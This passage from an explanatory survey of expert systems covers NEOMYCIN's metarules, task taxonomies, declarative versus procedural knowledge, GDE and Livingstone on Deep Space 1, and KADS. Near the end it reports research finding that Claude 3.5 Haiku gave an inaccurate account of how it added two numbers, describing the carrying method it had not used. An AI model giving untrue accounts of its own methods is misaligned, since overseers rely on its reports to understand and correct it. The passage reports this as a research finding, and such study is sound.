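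NEOMYCIN's clearest advantage was that people could read and change its strategy in one place. With Davis's approach, ten infections might need ten metarules about common causes. NEOMYCIN needed only one, though someone still had to label the causes of all ten infections. So the number of entries might be about the same, but the principle appeared only once, in a form a tutor could teach.

Nobody had recorded the strategy behind MYCIN's rules. Uncovering it took many hours of work with the people who wrote the rules, and Clancey had to draw diagrams of the rules to find it. He expected a doctor new to MYCIN to have similar trouble changing the program. *Major Lessons from This Work* suggests, from limited experience with NEOMYCIN and related programs, that separating the kinds of knowledge makes a system easier to build and maintain.

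There was much less evidence that NEOMYCIN improved diagnosis or teaching. MYCIN had already performed well without this extra knowledge, so the case for NEOMYCIN rested mainly on explanation, teaching and unusual cases. Clancey supported the design with examples and a working program, but reported no trial comparing students taught by the two systems. In 1984 *Additional Knowledge Structures* said it was too early to draw conclusions. Clancey later turned NEOMYCIN into a shell called HERACLES, which kept the diagnostic procedure so that builders could adapt it to other fields.

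### Choosing among the metarules

A sceptic might object that metaknowledge only moves the problem up a level, because a program that needs metarules to choose among its rules may also need something else to choose among its metarules.

Davis and Buchanan allowed for several levels of metarules. Second-level metarules could direct the first level, third-level ones could direct the second, and so on. The program would search upward until it found no higher set, then work back down. The upward search always ends, but the program runs the rules in the highest set in whatever order it finds them. The four metarules they print for MYCIN all belong to the first level, so they are no evidence that higher levels were useful.

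At the top level of NEOMYCIN, the metarules for choosing questions refer to several kinds of link between a finding and a disease, and Clancey put them in an arbitrary order. He did not add a higher level to order them because he had no theory of which kind of link should come first. Another group of metarules follows a real strategy, considering alternatives at the same level before moving to narrower categories. But NEOMYCIN represents this strategy only by the order of the metarules, much as rule 543 leaves a strategy implicit in the order of its conditions. Clancey found the same problem in MOLGEN, whose policy of least commitment depended partly on numerical priorities that the program could not have explained.

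The extra level is still useful, although the sceptic is right that some decisions about order remain unexplained at the top. NEOMYCIN's metarules are more general than the medical rules they control, so one correction to the strategy can apply to many diseases. A student can also learn to consider common causes first without knowing how the program orders its other metarules. The gain depends on the upper level being simpler than the one below it, which was true of NEOMYCIN but not of MYCIN's disease-specific metarules.

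Metarules also shift part of the difficulty to labelling the knowledge. A metarule about unusual causes works only if somebody has decided which causes are unusual and has made similar decisions throughout the knowledge base. Clancey warned that this labelling could turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his own knowledge", and he expected it to require considerable help and patience.

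## How advisory, diagnostic and planning systems differ

The table compares two advisory, two diagnostic and two planning systems.

| | MYCIN | Nationality Act program | INTERNIST-1 | DXplain | R1 | MOLGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Advisory | Advisory | Diagnostic | Diagnostic | Planning | Planning |
| Input | Patient's history, signs and laboratory results | Facts such as birth date and parents | Findings present and absent | Findings | Customer's order | Goal of an experiment |
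| Output | Likely organisms and a drug treatment | Whether a person is a citizen, and under which section | One or more diseases | Ranked list of diseases | Completed order and assembly diagrams | Laboratory steps and materials |
| Selects or constructs its answer | Selects organisms, constructs drug combinations | Selects | Selects diseases one at a time | Selects | Constructs | Constructs |
| Direction of reasoning | Mostly backward from its goal | Backward from the query | From findings to diseases, then back to new questions | From findings to diseases | Forward from the order | Both ways between goal and materials |
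| Uncertainty | Certainty factors | None in the rules; the user judges vague terms | Numerical scores | Ranking by fit with the findings | None in the rules | None in the constraints; guesses when stuck |
| Who acts on the result | Doctor | The person asking | Doctor | Doctor | Factory technicians | Geneticist |
| Test of success | Specialists rated its prescriptions | A few trial cases, with no count of errors | Known diagnoses in 19 published cases | Known diagnoses in 36 unpublished cases | Experts checked 50 orders; factories later reported problems | One plan matched a published experiment |

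Only the row on selecting and constructing roughly follows the three types, and even there MYCIN's drug combinations are an exception. How a system handles uncertainty depends more on its field than on its type. The three medical programs weigh their evidence because it is uncertain, while the nationality program and R1 just apply their rules. Reichgelt and van Harmelen's *Criteria for Choosing Representation Languages and Control Regimes for Expert Systems* treats certainty as a property of the subject matter, separate from the task.

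The direction of reasoning is an equally poor guide to a system's type. Gevarter (1982), in *An Overview of Expert Systems*, recommends forward chaining when a problem starts from data and backward chaining when it starts from a goal or hypothesis, and gives diagnosis as an example of both. Gevarter also found that programs with the same function had little in common in design. The terms can also mislead, as with R1, whose rules chained forward. Clancey (1985), in *Heuristic Classification*, points out that the program as a whole worked towards goals because it set up its subproblems by a fixed procedure.

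### Advice is a role

Diagnosis and planning are tasks, whereas advising is a role a program plays towards its user. Reichgelt and van Harmelen distinguish three such roles. An advisory system proposes a solution and looks for another if the user rejects it. An imperative system makes the final decision, as a program would if it controlled a power station without human intervention. A criticising system comments on a solution that the user has already worked out.

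One program can perform several tasks and play a different role in each. Reichgelt and van Harmelen divide MYCIN's work into four steps: deciding whether there is a significant infection, identifying the organisms, selecting a set of drugs, and choosing the best combination and dose. They call the first two steps classification and the last two design. They call MYCIN "dictatorial" about the infection, because the doctor could not reject its conclusions, but advisory about the drugs, because the doctor could refuse one and get another proposal. MYCIN therefore fits all three types, since it diagnosed an infection, designed a treatment and advised a doctor.

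The nationality program is advisory. It determines which legal category fits a set of facts, a task that is neither diagnosis nor planning. R1 had a planning task, and Reichgelt and van Harmelen class it as dictatorial because a user could not reject one configuration and ask for another.

Programs can also criticise users' solutions in different kinds of task. The program ATTENDING commented on doctors' plans for anaesthesia. Such a program can work out its own solution and compare it with the user's, or it can look for mistakes that specialists often make. AT&T's configurator PROSE could both construct and criticise configurations.

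A system's role affects how engineers write the program. An advisory system has to store which proposals the user has rejected. If it also records the reasons for its conclusions, it can keep the conclusions that a rejection does not affect instead of deriving them again.

The threefold division is still useful for deciding how to test a system. Researchers can compare a diagnosis with a pathologist's later findings, as the INTERNIST-1 team did. There is often no single right prescription, so the MYCIN team had to ask specialists for their opinions, and the specialists often disagreed. Engineers can test a configuration by assembling the machine. The systems also differ in what work they leave to the user. A doctor with a list of diseases from DXplain still has to settle on one and choose a treatment, whereas a technician with R1's diagrams can start building.

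### Longer lists of tasks

Stefik and colleagues list six tasks, including diagnosis, planning and design but not advice. The other three are interpretation, monitoring and prediction. Interpretation means working out what data mean, as DENDRAL did with mass spectra. Monitoring means interpreting signals continuously and raising an alarm when somebody needs to intervene. Prediction means forecasting from a model of the past and present.

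The six tasks overlap. Diagnosis includes interpretation, monitoring is partly diagnosis, and planning requires prediction. The list is most useful for the difficulties it identifies in each task. For example, an interpretation system may have to discard a reading that contradicts the others, and a prediction system has to allow for several possible futures.

A monitoring program must handle a case that changes while it is working, which none of the six systems in the table had to do. VM, which watched patients on breathing machines after surgery, took new measurements every 2 or 10 minutes and had to finish its reasoning before the next set arrived. What counted as abnormal also depended on the patient's situation, so VM set new expected ranges for pulse, blood pressure and carbon dioxide when a patient moved from the machine to a T-piece, a simpler device for supplying oxygen.

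Hayes-Roth, Waterman and Lenat listed ten types of expert system in their 1983 book *Building Expert Systems*. Reichgelt and van Harmelen object that some of the ten are special cases or combinations of others; removing these leaves four types.

| Type | What the system does | Reichgelt and van Harmelen's view |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Describes a situation from sensor data | Basic |
| Prediction | Infers the likely consequences of a situation | Basic |
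| Diagnosis | Infers malfunctions from observations | Special case of interpretation |
| Design | Configures objects under constraints | Basic |
| Planning | Designs actions | Special case of design |
| Monitoring | Compares observations with the points where a plan could fail | Basic |
| Debugging | Prescribes remedies for malfunctions | Special case of planning, possibly combined with diagnosis |
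| Repair | Carries out a plan to apply a remedy | Combination |
| Instruction | Diagnoses and corrects students' behaviour | Combination |
| Control | Interprets, predicts, repairs and monitors a system's behaviour | Combination |

They also complain that the book gives no reason for including these combinations and leaving out others. In their shorter list, R1 and MOLGEN do the same kind of work. R1 arranges components in space, and MOLGEN arranges actions in time.

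However, merging diagnosis with interpretation loses a useful distinction. As Clancey points out, a diagnostician compares a faulty device with one that works properly. A chemist interpreting a spectrum makes no such comparison, because the molecule isn't faulty.

Clancey's own scheme is based on systems, which are sets of interacting parts that turn inputs into outputs, such as a computer or the human body. People either construct systems or interpret them, and they can interpret a system in three ways, depending on what is unknown. A mechanic who turns the key and hears nothing knows the input and the output, and must identify the state of the car. An engineer who understands the car can predict what turning the key will do. A driver who wants a certain speed must find the input that produces it, which is control. Clancey treats diagnosis as a kind of identification. In this scheme, MYCIN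 monitors the patient's state, then diagnoses the type of disease, identifies the bacteria and finally modifies the body with drugs.

Stefik and colleagues went on to match problems with search methods. They began with small problems that had reliable, unchanging data, then relaxed these assumptions one at a time. Reichgelt and van Harmelen wanted this kind of guidance but thought this version too narrow, because it hardly covered how to represent knowledge. They also objected that it treated unreliable data and unreliable rules alike. As an alternative, they proposed criteria for describing a task and its field, but admitted they had not yet worked out systematically which methods suited which criteria.

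### Abstract, match, refine

Clancey thought it more revealing to ask whether a program selects its answer or constructs it. He studied twelve programs in detail and found that they selected answers in a similar way, which he named heuristic classification. It has three steps, shown here with his example from MYCIN:

1. Abstract the data. An adult patient has a white blood cell count below 2,500, which is low. A low count is called leukopenia. Leukopenia is a form of immunosuppression, and an immunosuppressed patient is a compromised host.
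2. Match heuristically. Being a compromised host suggests a Gram-negative infection.
3. Refine the answer. An *E. coli* infection is one kind of Gram-negative infection, and other evidence, such as Gram-negative rods growing in a culture, can support it.

The abstraction step moves from specific to more general categories of patient, the heuristic match links a category of patient to a category of disease, and the refinement step moves down to more specific diseases. The heuristic match saves a great deal of searching because it skips the causes in between, but skipping them also means it can fail. For example, weak defences make some infections more likely but don't show that a particular patient has one.

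The three steps describe how the facts support the conclusion, but a program need not follow them in that order. MYCIN chained backward from the organisms to the facts. The steps also make the program look more orderly than it was. Clancey acknowledged that MYCIN had no well-developed classification of patients, and that even the medical links were hard to define. A low white cell count might cause immunosuppression, result from it or be one form of it, and a doctor can treat the patient without knowing which.

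The same method works for advice outside medicine. GRUNDY, a program that recommended books, might infer that a reader who watched no television was educated. It matched educated people with books that had an intelligent main character, then picked a title. Its reasoning closely resembled MYCIN's, although its task was not diagnosis. Clancey's choice of programs made this result more likely, however, because five of the twelve were built on the shell EMYCIN, which suited problems with a fixed list of answers.

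### When the list becomes too long

Heuristic classification works only if somebody can list the possible answers in advance, and a program can check every answer only if the list is short enough. Stefik and colleagues assume that a computer takes 25 milliseconds to check each candidate. At that rate, it could check INTERNIST-1's 500 diseases in 12.5 seconds, every pair of diseases in about 52 minutes, and every set of three, of which there are 20.7 million, in about six days.

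INTERNIST-1 avoided considering combinations of diseases by selecting one at a time, but it could not undo an early mistake. Its designer, Harry Pople, concluded that selection could solve only routine diagnostic problems. When several diseases interact, a program may have to construct an explanation. ABEL, another medical program, built a separate model of the patient for each hypothesis, in which one disease could mask or add to the effects of another.

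Planning programs sometimes select. Peter Friedland's MOLGEN planner began by choosing an outline from a stored set of experiments, which Clancey counts as classification. R1 could also have selected its answers if DEC had sold only a short list of standard machines. GRUNDY selected existing books, and Clancey notes that it would have had to write a new one to construct an answer. He therefore insists that heuristic classification is a method and that there is no such thing as a "classification problem", since the same task may call for selection in one setting and construction in another.

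A program that constructs its answers usually cannot try every possibility. R1 had far too many possible configurations to check them all, and it avoided most of the searching by making its decisions in a fixed order. Gevarter lists both R1 and MYCIN as programs that searched exhaustively. For R1, that may be true of some small subtasks, but not of the whole task.

The exception is a program that, like DENDRAL, can rule out whole groups of candidates before completing any of them. Stefik's program GA1 worked out the structure of DNA molecules from the pieces left after enzymes had cut them. If an enzyme cuts a ring of DNA into pieces of length 3 and 7, GA1 can reject every arrangement in which a piece of length 2 lies between two neighbouring cuts by that enzyme, without completing any of them. Some of its problems had several billion possible arrangements, yet most took only a few seconds.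 Usually 20 or 30 candidates remained after this pruning, and one or two of them fitted all the data. A planning program can seldom do this, because half-finished plans are hard to judge.

Clancey suggests that before knowledge engineers ask whether a tool is good for diagnosis, they should ask whether they can list the solutions in advance. If they can, a simple shell such as EMYCIN may be enough. Otherwise, the program needs somewhere to keep a partly built solution, operations for extending it, and a way to handle choices that turn out badly.

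### Generic tasks

Chandrasekaran, in *Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems*, divides the work more finely. Each generic task has a defined input and output, its own form of knowledge and its own procedure. The article describes five:

- Hierarchical classification places a case as precisely as possible in a tree of categories.
- Hypothesis matching rates how well a single hypothesis fits the data.
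- Knowledge-directed information passing infers a missing fact from related facts.
- Abductive assembly combines hypotheses into the best overall explanation.
- Plan selection and refinement chooses a stored plan for an object and fills in the details part by part.

Diagnosis combines several of these tasks, so it is not on the list. For a car that will not start, a program built this way would first classify the fault, starting with broad categories such as electrical faults and fuel faults. It would use hypothesis matching to rate each category, and information passing to infer facts the driver had not supplied. If it rejected fuel faults, it would never check for an empty tank or a blocked fuel line. It would then assemble an explanation from the remaining hypotheses, at each step adding the best one for the most important unexplained finding. Later it would remove any hypothesis that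 had become unnecessary. This stage has few combinations to try because classification has already eliminated most candidates.

Chandrasekaran finds the same tasks in older programs. MYCIN used classification and a form of information passing to identify organisms, then plan selection to choose drugs. Parts of INTERNIST-1 performed abductive assembly, and R1 used a simplified form of plan selection and refinement. But Clancey counts MYCIN's choice of drugs as construction, because the program generated combinations from general instructions about how many drugs to use and how highly to rank them. Both descriptions are reasonable, because only the instructions, not the combinations, were fixed in advance.

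Chandrasekaran's group built a separate programming tool for each generic task, so that knowledge engineers could work with categories and plans instead of bare rules. The engineers still had to decide which tasks a new problem contained. One commentator, in *Responses to "Generic Tasks as Building Blocks for Knowledge-Based Systems"*, found the analysis "very plausible" but thought testing it would require a comparable analysis of the experts. Others asked for a way to map a field's knowledge onto the generic tasks. In *An answer to commentators on the paper "Generic tasks as building blocks"*, Chandrasekaran agreed that this step was very important and said his laboratory had developed guidance for specific classes of problem.

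## Declarative, procedural and metaknowledge across the cases

Two systems with the same task can hold their knowledge in different forms. INTERNIST-1 diagnosed from lists of findings, while other programs diagnose from a description of how a device works.

The division into declarative and procedural knowledge resembles the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle's 1945 distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Ryle imagined a strong chess player teaching a weak one every rule and maxim he can think of; the pupil can recite them all and may still play badly. Ryle also argued that intelligent action cannot always depend on consulting a maxim first, because choosing the right maxim also takes intelligence and would require a further maxim. The sceptic's objection to metarules has the same form.

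More than forty years later, Smith (1988), in *Knowing How vs. Knowing That*, found that analytic philosophers still gave most of their attention to knowledge expressed in words. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, rejects Ryle's division and argues that knowing how to do something is the same as knowing a fact.

It is also unclear how much artificial intelligence took from Ryle. *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), a blog post critical of Stanley, discusses the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner, who trace the distinction to AI and think it concerned how best to implement knowledge. If they are right, engineers can leave the philosophical question open. Even if a mechanic's skill consists entirely of facts, someone still has to decide whether a program should store it as statements or steps.

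### Statements against procedures

In the early 1970s, AI researchers were divided over that decision. Terry Winograd, who had written a well-known program that discussed and moved toy blocks, described the dispute in a 1975 book chapter. His *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974) had compared formal logic with ordinary programs as ways of storing knowledge.

In logic, each fact holds whatever else the system contains, so people can add facts one at a time. But a system that reasons by logic has no guide to which facts are relevant, and may try any that fit. Winograd reported that such systems had worked only with tiny collections, usually fewer than a hundred facts and often fewer than ten. When knowledge is written as a program, the programmer has already decided which piece to use at each point, so the system spends no time choosing. However, a later change to one part can upset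 other parts that rely on it.

The rule for an adder, a circuit that adds two numbers, can be declarative ("the output equals the sum of the two inputs") or procedural ("read the two inputs, add them and send the result to the output").

| Question | Statement | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs are 6 and 6. What is the output? | 12 | 12 |
| The output is 10 and one input is 6. What is the other? | 4 | No answer |
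| Can inputs of 6 and 6 give an output of 10? | No | No answer, unless another program runs it and compares the results |
| What should the program do next? | No answer | The next step |

The procedure cannot answer the second question, so a programmer would have to write another one that subtracts. The statement covers both directions, but it needs a general program that can rearrange equations and choose which to work on.

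Procedures have a clearer advantage when actions change things. Srinu Kavi's thesis *Knowledge Based Systems* gives the example of a robot that lifts one toy block while a second block rests on a third. A person assumes that the second block stays where it is. A system built from statements needs another statement to establish this, and must apply it whenever someone asks about those two blocks. A program for lifting blocks can leave the rest of its record unchanged, provided it lifts only blocks with nothing on top.

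In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert held that intelligence depends on using large amounts of varied knowledge in procedural ways, not on a few general principles.

New programming languages offered a compromise. In Planner, a programmer labelled each piece of knowledge with the result it could achieve, and the system looked up the pieces that matched its current goal. One entry in Winograd's example reads like a statement that block A is on block B if A is on something that is itself on B. The next is a small program that puts one block on another by clearing the lower block, grasping the upper one, moving it and letting go. Planner stored both in the same format. By 1984 Kavi thought the dispute had faded without being resolved. Each form could in principle express whatever the other could, and expert systems had kept the practical difficulties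 manageable by staying within narrow fields.

### Procedure hidden in the order of rules

Production rules look declarative, and Hillyer (1985), in *A Knowledge-Based Expert Systems Primer and Catalog*, reserves the word "pure" for systems whose rules are entirely so. In other systems, part of a rule could be a piece of program. The order of the rules can also act as a procedure, even when each rule is a plain statement. Take two rules about stacked blocks:

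1. X is above Y if X is on Y.
2. X is above Y if X is on Z and Z is above Y.

Suppose block A is on B, and B is on C. When a user asks Prolog whether A is above C, it tries rule 1, which fails because A is not directly on C. It then tries rule 2, finds that A is on B, and uses rule 1 to show that B is above C, so it answers yes.

If rule 2 is put first and its two conditions are swapped, it reads "X is above Y if Z is above Y and X is on Z". Both rules mean what they meant before, but Prolog takes rules from top to bottom and conditions from left to right. To show that A is above C, it must first find something above C, so it applies the same rule again and must again find something above C. It never checks which block is on which, and runs until it exhausts the computer's memory. Whoever writes the rules has to know how Prolog will use them, which is procedural knowledge that neither rule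 states. Such knowledge was also implicit in the order of MYCIN's conditions and in R1's preference for specific rules.

### Sorting the systems

Every system in the earlier sections contains both declarative and procedural knowledge, and each has something that is hard to place.

| System | Declarative | Procedural | Metaknowledge | Hard to place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Tables of drugs and bacteria | Method for choosing a drug combination | A few metarules | The medical rules |
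| Nationality Act program | Clauses stating the law | Prolog's order of search | Almost none | "Unless the contrary is shown" |
| INTERNIST-1 and DXplain | Disease profiles | Scoring and ranking | None kept separately | The weights on findings |
| R1 | Database of components | Sequence of six subtasks | Markers tying rules to tasks | The configuration rules |
| MOLGEN | Descriptions of laboratory materials | Design operations | Strategy layer | The laboratory steps |
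| TEIRESIAS | MYCIN's rules, read as data | Dialogue with the expert | Rule models, schemas, templates and metarules | The metarules |
| NEOMYCIN | Diseases, causes and categories | Diagnostic strategy | General metarules | The metarules |

MYCIN's streptococcus rule can be declarative or procedural, depending on which program is using it. TEIRESIAS treats it as a statement about bacteria when comparing it with other rules, while MYCIN chains backward through it to determine what to find out, first the Gram stain, then the shape, then the growth. R1's power-supply rule is closer to a procedure, because its conditions include the task in progress and its conclusion is an action. It also contains the fact that a unibus adaptor needs a particular regulator, but nobody could use that fact for another purpose without extracting it from the rule.

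The import numbers in INTERNIST-1 are ambiguous in another way. An import of 5 can mean that a finding is medically serious, or it can be an instruction to subtract 40 points from any disease that does not explain the finding. Jack Myers could judge the medical meaning without knowing the points, but changing the points would change the diagnoses.

MOLGEN's laboratory steps are procedures for a technician, but the program used them mostly as descriptions, to predict what a step would produce and which materials it required. So a written procedure is declarative knowledge for a program that reasons about it and procedural knowledge for whoever carries it out.

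Declarative and procedural knowledge differ in form, whereas metaknowledge is defined by its subject, the system's own knowledge, and can take either form. A rule model in TEIRESIAS is declarative metaknowledge because it describes what a group of rules has in common. NEOMYCIN's strategy of pursuing common causes before unusual ones is procedural metaknowledge. Instead of sorting knowledge under three headings, it is clearer to classify each piece twice, by how the system stores it and by whether it concerns the outside world or the system itself.

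### Diagnosis from a model of a device

Programs that diagnose a device from a description of its parts separate statements from procedure most cleanly. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, contrasts this approach with MYCIN's, which relied on specialists' experience. A program working from first principles has only the device's design and some observations, with no rules such as "when this symptom appears, that part has usually failed".

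de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, demonstrate their program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), on a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. The five inputs are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Multiplier M1 receives 3 and 2, M2 receives 2 and 3, and M3 receives 2 and 3, so each should produce 6. Adder A1 adds the results from M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those from M2 and M3. Both adders should therefore give 12. A1's output reads 10, and A2's reads 12.

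GDE looks for conflicts, which are sets of components that cannot all be working. The reading of 10 leads directly to one conflict, {A1, M1, M2}. If all three components worked, A1's output would be 12, so at least one of them has failed.

The other conflict is less obvious, because it involves the output that looks correct:

1. If M1 works, it produces 6.
2. If A1 works as well, its output of 10 must be 6 plus 4, so M2 is producing 4.
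3. If M3 works, it produces 6.
4. If A2 works, it adds 4 and 6 to give 10.

A2's output is actually 12, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working. Step 2 can run the adder's rule backward, from the output to an input, because GDE holds the rule as a statement.

A diagnosis has to include at least one component from each conflict, or it would leave a contradiction unexplained. Reiter calls such a collection a hitting set, and proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets, from which no component can be removed without missing a conflict. A1 and M1 each belong to both conflicts, so each is a diagnosis by itself. M2 belongs only to {A1, M1, M2}, so it needs a partner from {A1, A2, M1, M3}. That partner must be A2 or M3, since A1 or M1 would be enough without M2. The four diagnoses are therefore {A1}, {M1}, {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}.

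In both pairs, one fault must hide the effect of the other. If M2 produces 4, A1's output falls to 10, as observed. A2's output should also fall to 10, unless M3 is faulty too and produces 8. A program that assumed a single fault would never find this combination.

With five components, there are 32 combinations of working and broken parts. The two readings rule out only five, because any combination that contains one of the four minimal diagnoses is still possible, including the one in which all five components are broken. GDE doesn't have to list the remaining 27, since the four minimal diagnoses describe them all.

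It also uses estimates of how often each component fails. If each fails independently one time in a hundred, a particular pair will fail together one time in ten thousand, so the most likely causes are A1 and M1, either of which could be the only fault. GDE then picks the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty on average, which here is M1's output. If the output is 4, M1 is broken and that explains all the readings. If it is 6, M1 alone can't explain them, and A1 becomes the most likely cause.

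GDE separates the kinds of knowledge more thoroughly than any of the rule-based systems. The circuit description contains only statements about components and connections, and the method for finding conflicts is not specific to circuits, so an engineer can replace the description without changing the method. GDE also records which components each prediction depends on. This record is metaknowledge because it concerns the program's own conclusions.

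Such a program needs no description of how parts fail, so it can locate a fault that no specialist has seen. But it depends on an accurate description of a working device, which engineers have for a circuit but doctors do not have for a patient. De Kleer and Williams also assumed that a component's behaviour does not change over time, which excludes faults that come and go. Reiter showed that his method is not always computable, because no procedure can determine whether every set of statements in a sufficiently expressive logic is consistent. It is computable for many practical devices, including switching circuits.

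### Livingstone aboard Deep Space 1

Livingstone, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center, used this approach to diagnose and repair spacecraft. Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, explain its model with a valve driver, the electronics that pass commands to a valve. The driver can be on, off, in a resettable fault, or permanently failed. It passes an "open" command to the valve when it is on and passes nothing when it is off. If it has a resettable fault, a reset command turns it on again.

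Livingstone used these statements to work out what state the spacecraft was in, by comparing the commands sent and the sensor readings with what the model predicted for each possible state. It also used them to recover from faults, by searching the same model for commands that would achieve the current goal. The statement about resets could therefore help explain why a valve had stayed shut and suggest how to open it.

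The best way to recover from a failure was not always obvious. Williams and Nayak describe the engine system of the Cassini spacecraft, which had two main engines and many valves. Some valves could change state only once and used a lot of power. If the left engine overheated, the best response was to fire just two of these single-use valves and open some ordinary ones to bring the right engine into use.

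To respond quickly, Livingstone used a much simpler logic than Reiter's, with a fixed number of variables that each had a few possible values. It also considered only repairs that would reach the goal in the next state. In a ground simulation, Livingstone and two companion programs steered a spacecraft into orbit around Saturn despite at least half a dozen failures, some of them unexpected bugs in the simulator.

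In May 1999 Livingstone flew on Deep Space 1 as the diagnostic part of Remote Agent, which also had a planner and an executive that carried out the plans. JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* describes how the parts worked together. If the camera did not respond, the executive consulted Livingstone, which might suggest switching the camera off and on again. If that failed, the executive asked the planner for a new plan. If the problem was too serious, the software waited for help from Earth.

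The experiment began on 17 May, and Remote Agent ran the spacecraft for nearly a day. According to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), Remote Agent did not shut down the ion engine when it should have the next morning, and engineers found a problem in the component that issued commands. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the run ended early with about 70 per cent of its objectives met. The team quickly designed a six-hour run to cover the rest.

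That run, on 21 May, included three simulated faults. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, the software reactivated an electronics unit that seemed to have failed. It then correctly attributed a faulty reading to the sensor rather than the device it was measuring, and detected a thruster that was stuck off.

The hardware faults in the flight were all simulated, but the software received the same signals that real faults would have produced. The flight therefore showed that model-based diagnosis could run on a spacecraft's own computer, within 32 megabytes of memory. It provided little evidence about unexpected faults, which the Saturn simulation tested better. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports that NASA later tried a more powerful version of Livingstone on the satellite Earth Observing-1, again with simulated faults.

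### Heuristic and structural knowledge, and the layers of KADS

Several writers have divided knowledge into more kinds than declarative, procedural and metaknowledge. John Durkin's 1994 textbook on expert systems adds heuristic knowledge and structural knowledge, which describes how rules, concepts and objects are related. Durkin places rules under procedural knowledge.

Kavi's thesis, drawing on a 1977 report by Barnett and Bernstein, has a different list of five:

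| Kind | What it covers | Kavi's example |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Causes, implications and inferences | MYCIN's rules |
| Plans of action | How to achieve something in the world | NOAH |
| Declaratives | Objects, definitions and relationships | CADUCEUS, with about 100,000 links between diseases and symptoms |
| Meta properties | Knowledge for checking that results are consistent and reliable | TEIRESIAS |
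| Advice | "Soft" knowledge from experience, rarely in textbooks | None given |

Kavi classes MYCIN's rules as methods, while Durkin would class them as procedural knowledge, and many of them are also heuristics. The headings overlap because they classify knowledge by different properties. "Heuristic" describes how reliable a piece of knowledge is, and a rule of thumb can be a statement or a procedure. "Structural" describes what the knowledge is about, and most structural knowledge is declarative. Durkin's additions are still a useful checklist for a knowledge engineer, who might otherwise record an expert's rules and forget to ask how the categories in them fit together.

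KADS, a European method for designing knowledge-based systems that began in the 1980s, sorts knowledge by function. Its domain layer holds the concepts and facts of the field. Its inference layer lists the basic reasoning steps and the role of each piece of domain knowledge in them. Its task layer sets the goals and the order of the steps. Early versions had a fourth, strategic layer for choosing among tasks.

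In the multiplier circuit, the domain layer would contain the statement that an adder's output is the sum of its inputs. The inference layer would contain steps such as predicting a value, comparing it with a reading and proposing a diagnosis. Those steps would treat the multiplier M1 as a possibly faulty component. The task layer would direct the program to repeat the steps and take measurements until one diagnosis was much more likely than the others.

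KADS divides procedural knowledge into an inference layer and a task layer. "Compare the prediction with the reading" is an inference step, while "measure again if two suspects remain" belongs to the task layer. A designer can then reuse the inference step in a different order for another task. NEOMYCIN had already separated medical facts from strategy similarly, but KADS made the separation part of the design, before anyone had written a rule. The finished program did not have to keep the layers apart, so it could be unclear even if the KADS model was clear.

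### Written skills and self-knowledge in language models

A language model holds most of its knowledge in numerical weights, and nobody has labelled which parts are declarative or procedural. The old categories are easier to apply to the files people write for AI agents.

In October 2025 Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, which are folders of instructions for such agents. The main file in each folder begins with the skill's name and a short description. The agent starts work with only the names and descriptions of its skills. If a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the full instructions, and it opens any other files in the folder only when it needs them.

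A skill for preparing expense claims might contain a description of when to use it (metaknowledge), a sequence of steps (procedural knowledge) and a table of spending limits (declarative knowledge). The description works much like a metarule, because it controls when the agent uses the rest of the skill. But MYCIN applied a metarule whenever its conditions held, whereas a language model has to judge whether a description fits and may overlook a skill it needs.

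SkillsBench, a set of tests from 2026, compared agents that had no skills, agents with skills prepared for them, and agents that wrote their own. The prepared skills raised the average success rate but made results worse on some tasks. The skills that agents wrote themselves did not improve the average. Feigenbaum found that human experts also had trouble putting what they knew into words.

A model's account of its own methods can also be wrong. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. This is a correct procedure for addition, but not the one the model had used. MYCIN answered HOW questions from a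 record of the rules it had used, so its answers could not be wrong in this way.

Other tests measure whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. AbstentionBench, from 2025, includes questions that have no known answer, rest on a false assumption or leave out necessary information. A model does well by declining to answer them. Larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones, and extra training in reasoning made models worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, which that training focuses on.

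## Expert systems beside machine learning and language models

Every useful program contains some knowledge, so having knowledge isn't enough to distinguish expert systems from other programs. Bobrow and colleagues give the example of a payroll program, which contains a good deal of accounting and tax law. An ordinary payroll program can use that law only to calculate people's pay. If an employee asks how much tax two more deductions would save, a programmer has to write new code. A payroll program built as an expert system could answer from the rules it already has.

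In machine learning, a program adjusts its own numbers to fit examples, so nobody has to write the rules. A simple case is SPIDeRR, a research system that estimates a person's chance of having certain rheumatic diseases. As Villalobos-Quesada explains in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, researchers chose what to ask about, including symptoms such as joint pain and morning stiffness. A statistical procedure then set each item's weight from people's answers. The weights no longer change, and anyone can inspect them. A language model also learns its numbers from examples, but it has billions of them, and a reader cannot tell from the numbers what the model has learned.

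| | Conventional program | Expert system | Small trained model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the knowledge | Programmers, working from a specification | Specialists or written rules | Examples with known outcomes | Very large amounts of text, then further training |
| Who can read and edit it | Programmers | Knowledge engineers, and often specialists | Statisticians can read the weights | Nobody directly, though users can change its instructions |
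| Tracing a conclusion | Step through the code | List the rules and facts used | Add up the weighted answers | Ask the model, or study its internal workings |
| Outside its field | Stops, or follows code that does not fit | Finds no rule, or applies one that does not fit | Still produces a number | Usually answers, rightly or wrongly |
| Updating | Rewrite the code | Add or change rules | Retrain on new examples | Retrain, or supply new documents |

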